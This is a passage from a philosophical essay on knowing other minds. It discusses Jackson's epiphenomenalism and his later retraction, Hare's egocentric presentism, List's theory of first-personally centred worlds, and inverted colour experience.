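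Jackson, who had defended the argument from analogy ten years earlier, replied that one effect of a cause can be evidence of another. Suppose I read in *The Times* that Spurs, a London football club, have won. I can be confident that *The Telegraph* has reported the win too, although neither newspaper copies the other. I reason back from the first report to the match, and then forward from the match to the second report. Similarly, I can reason back from Bob's cry to the state of his brain, and forward from that state to his pain.

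Reasoning forward requires some knowledge of what the common cause usually produces. I have this knowledge in the case of the match because I have seen many copies of *The Telegraph*. But I have never encountered any of Bob's pains, so I have to rely on what such brain states produce in me and assume that the same law holds for him. Jackson concedes that this inference is more dubious than the one about newspapers, but argues that epiphenomenalists are no worse off here than interactionists. He seems to be right, because an interactionist also has to assume that whatever causes such cries in me causes them in Bob.

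### The threat to my own pain

Jackson's reply also assumes that I know about my own pains. Yet if epiphenomenalism is true, I would say "It hurts" even if I felt nothing. Jackson's limited version of epiphenomenalism allows pain to cause an awareness of pain, which is another mental state. But unless that awareness can affect my brain, it can't affect what I say either.

Jackson later abandoned the view for a related reason. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that my knowledge of what pain is like comes from a trace that pain leaves in memory, and that even a false trace would give me that knowledge. He proposes a rough rule that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Mary's opinion about what red looks like has purely physical causes, so he concludes that what she learns on leaving her room is physical too. He says the point about the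 newspapers was true but doesn't help, because we know that two reports of a match have a common cause only because newspapers affect the people who read them.

Applied consistently, this reasoning does not lead to solipsism about minds. If a complete physical explanation of Bob's words is a reason to deny his ache, then a complete physical explanation of my words is a reason to deny mine. Illusionists come close to denying everyone's aches, including their own. Others, like Jackson in his later work, accept that everyone's pains exist and regard them as physical.

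The solipsist will say that I believe in my pain because I feel it, not because it explains something I said. This is a good answer, but it gives up the principle behind the surplus objection. On this answer, my pain exists even though nobody needs it to explain any behaviour. So the fact that nobody needs Bob's pain to explain his behaviour is no evidence that he lacks it, and we still have to choose between the general law and the law with an exception.

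### A pain that is present, full stop

Some philosophers believe that other people exist and have sensations, but give one person's experiences a special status. The best-known example is Caspar Hare's egocentric presentism. Markosian, in *Are You Special?*, a review of Hare's 2009 book, compares it to the view that one moment in time is objectively the present. Everybody agrees that my experiences are present to me and Bob's are present to Bob. Hare adds that one person's experiences are simply present, and not just present to somebody.

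If Bob and I both spill boiling water on our hands, only my pain is present in this absolute sense. Bob will say that his pain is present, and he has the same sort of grounds for this as I do. According to MIT News, Hare thinks we should regard such claims as "false, but rightly so".

Hare's main motive is to reconcile preferences that seem to conflict. Most of us would rather a stranger were scalded than ourselves, and some would prefer this even if several strangers were scalded. We also want the world to contain less pain overall. These preferences need not conflict if a pain that is present is worse than one that is absent. Markosian replies that this is the wrong way to find out what exists. He has many conflicting preferences and does not think this is a reason to adopt a strange theory of reality.

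Parsimony counts more clearly against Hare's view than against the zombie hypothesis, which makes one person an exception but removes billions of streams of experience. If Hare accepts that other people have experiences, he keeps everything in the ordinary view and adds a property, presence, that only one person's experiences have. Markosian asks why only one person's experiences should have presence, and why this person's, and finds that Hare addresses neither question. Hare finds it amazing that sentient creatures lived and died for millions of years with nothing present, until an unexceptional one called Caspar Hare was born.

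A defender could appeal to the headset and say that everyone needs a fact about whose view is showing. But if "I am N" only tells N where he is on the map, the ordinary view only has to allow that N's experiences are present to N. Only someone convinced that this leaves something out has reason to accept the added complexity of presence.

Whether Hare's view is solipsism depends on what an absent pain is. His publisher, Princeton University Press, presents the view as a version of solipsism, and Conitzer writes that Hare intends a weak and subtle version that does not deny other people's consciousness. On List's reading, however, other creatures are sentient only in the sense that they function as sentient creatures do, and their points of view are a kind of fiction. If Bob's burn hurts Bob as mine hurts me, Hare is not a solipsist about minds, but if Bob merely has inner states that play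 the role of pain, Hare's view is very close to the zombie hypothesis.

Giovanni Merlo, quoted in the first draft of *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness* (List 2023), holds a milder, related view. He thinks that reality is oriented towards one point of view, but that which one depends on the point of view from which one asks. Bob can then say, without being mistaken, that reality is oriented towards his. This removes most of the original view's oddity, but also much of what made my position special.

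### A world for each of us

List's own theory comes from four claims that seem plausible separately but cannot all be true:

1. Every conscious subject has first-person facts, such as the fact that I am in pain, which differ from third-person facts such as the fact that N is in pain.
2. More than one conscious subject is real.
3. All the facts of a world can hold together.
4. There is only one world.

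Suppose I have a headache and Bob feels fine. Then "I have a headache" is a fact from my point of view, and "I feel fine" is a fact from his. No single point of view includes both facts. If both are facts of one world, that world is incoherent.

Most materialists and dualists avoid the problem by rejecting the first claim. For them, the fact that I have a headache is just the fact that N has one, described by N. List interprets Hare as rejecting the second claim. The philosopher Kit Fine has described, without endorsing it, a view that rejects the third, on which reality is made of fragments that do not fit together.

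List tentatively gives up the fourth. He pairs the physical world we all share with each subject's perspective on it, and calls each pair a first-personally centred world. My world and Bob's are equally real and have all the same third-person facts, but each is present only for its own subject.

List's theory posits one world for every conscious creature. These worlds are all of the same kind, so on Lewis's view of parsimony their number does not matter. The theory's main disadvantage is that it adds a new category of fact, which someone who does not believe in irreducible first-person facts has no reason to accept. But it treats everyone alike, so it does not need a law with an exception or a property that belongs to one person.

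List's theory is not solipsism, because it holds that Bob's world is as real as mine, but he gives no independent proof of this. He thinks we can reasonably assume that there are several perspectives on the physical world unless we want to accept a strong form of solipsism, and he calls ascribing experiences to other people "an inferential leap of faith". A solipsist could adopt his whole framework and say that only one of the pairs is real, so the argument would return to symmetry and the general law.

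### When Bob says "red"

If Bob has experiences, I may still be wrong about what they are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a thin sceptical problem, in contrast to the thick problem of whether other people have minds at all. Thin problems often have ordinary solutions. For example, if I suspect that Bob is exaggerating his knee pain, I can watch how he takes the stairs when he thinks he is alone.

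Inverted colour experience is harder to detect. John Locke suggested in the seventeenth century that a violet might look to one person as a marigold looks to another. Suppose ripe tomatoes look to Bob as grass looks to me, and grass looks to him as tomatoes look to me. Bob learned the word "red" from tomatoes, as I did, so he calls them red. He stops at red lights and picks out tomatoes among their leaves as quickly as I do. Unlike my colour-blind friend, who gives himself away by confusing two jumpers, Bob never mixes up colours that I can tell apart.

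Some colour inversions would affect what people say. Dark blue still looks blue, but dark yellow looks olive or brown. If Bob's yellow and blue were swapped, an olive coat might look to him like just a darker shade of lemon, and he might wonder why other people call it a different colour. To stay hidden, an inversion would have to preserve every such relation between colours, and it is not obvious that any swap of human colours does.

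Another of Jackson's characters, Fred, makes it clearer what reports can convey. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups, and if someone shuffles them while he isn't looking, he sorts them into exactly the same groups again. He says that the two colours differ as much as yellow and blue do, and tests show that his eyes separate the wavelengths that sharply. We can therefore learn from Fred that he sees a colour we don't, which things have it and how much it differs from other colours, but not what it looks like.

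I can go further with Bob because his brain resembles mine. If one psychophysical law applies to both of us, and his visual system responds to tomatoes as mine does, then tomatoes look the same to us. I would need a special clause for Bob to suppose otherwise, and the earlier argument against such a clause applies here too. But the conclusion depends on details of his nervous system. If some of the nerves between his eyes and his brain were crossed, the general law might imply that his red is my green. Nobody knows exactly which similarities between brains matter. I therefore have better reason to believe that Bob sees colours than that his red is the same as mine.

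Pain seems easier, provided that the way it feels affects behaviour. If hitting his thumb with a hammer felt to Bob the way a warm bath feels to me, he would presumably take less care to avoid it. Epiphenomenalists can't argue this way, because they hold that feelings have no effect on behaviour. On their view, Bob might avoid pleasant sensations and complain about them. They can rule this out only by assuming that the same law links brain states to feelings in both of us.

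Jackson imagines that Fred leaves his body to science and that surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else. He thinks people would be excited because they would find out what the extra colour is like. But the recipient would find out only what experience Fred's optical system produces in its new owner. To know that Fred had seen the same colour, we would have to assume that the same nerves produce the same experience in anyone who has them.
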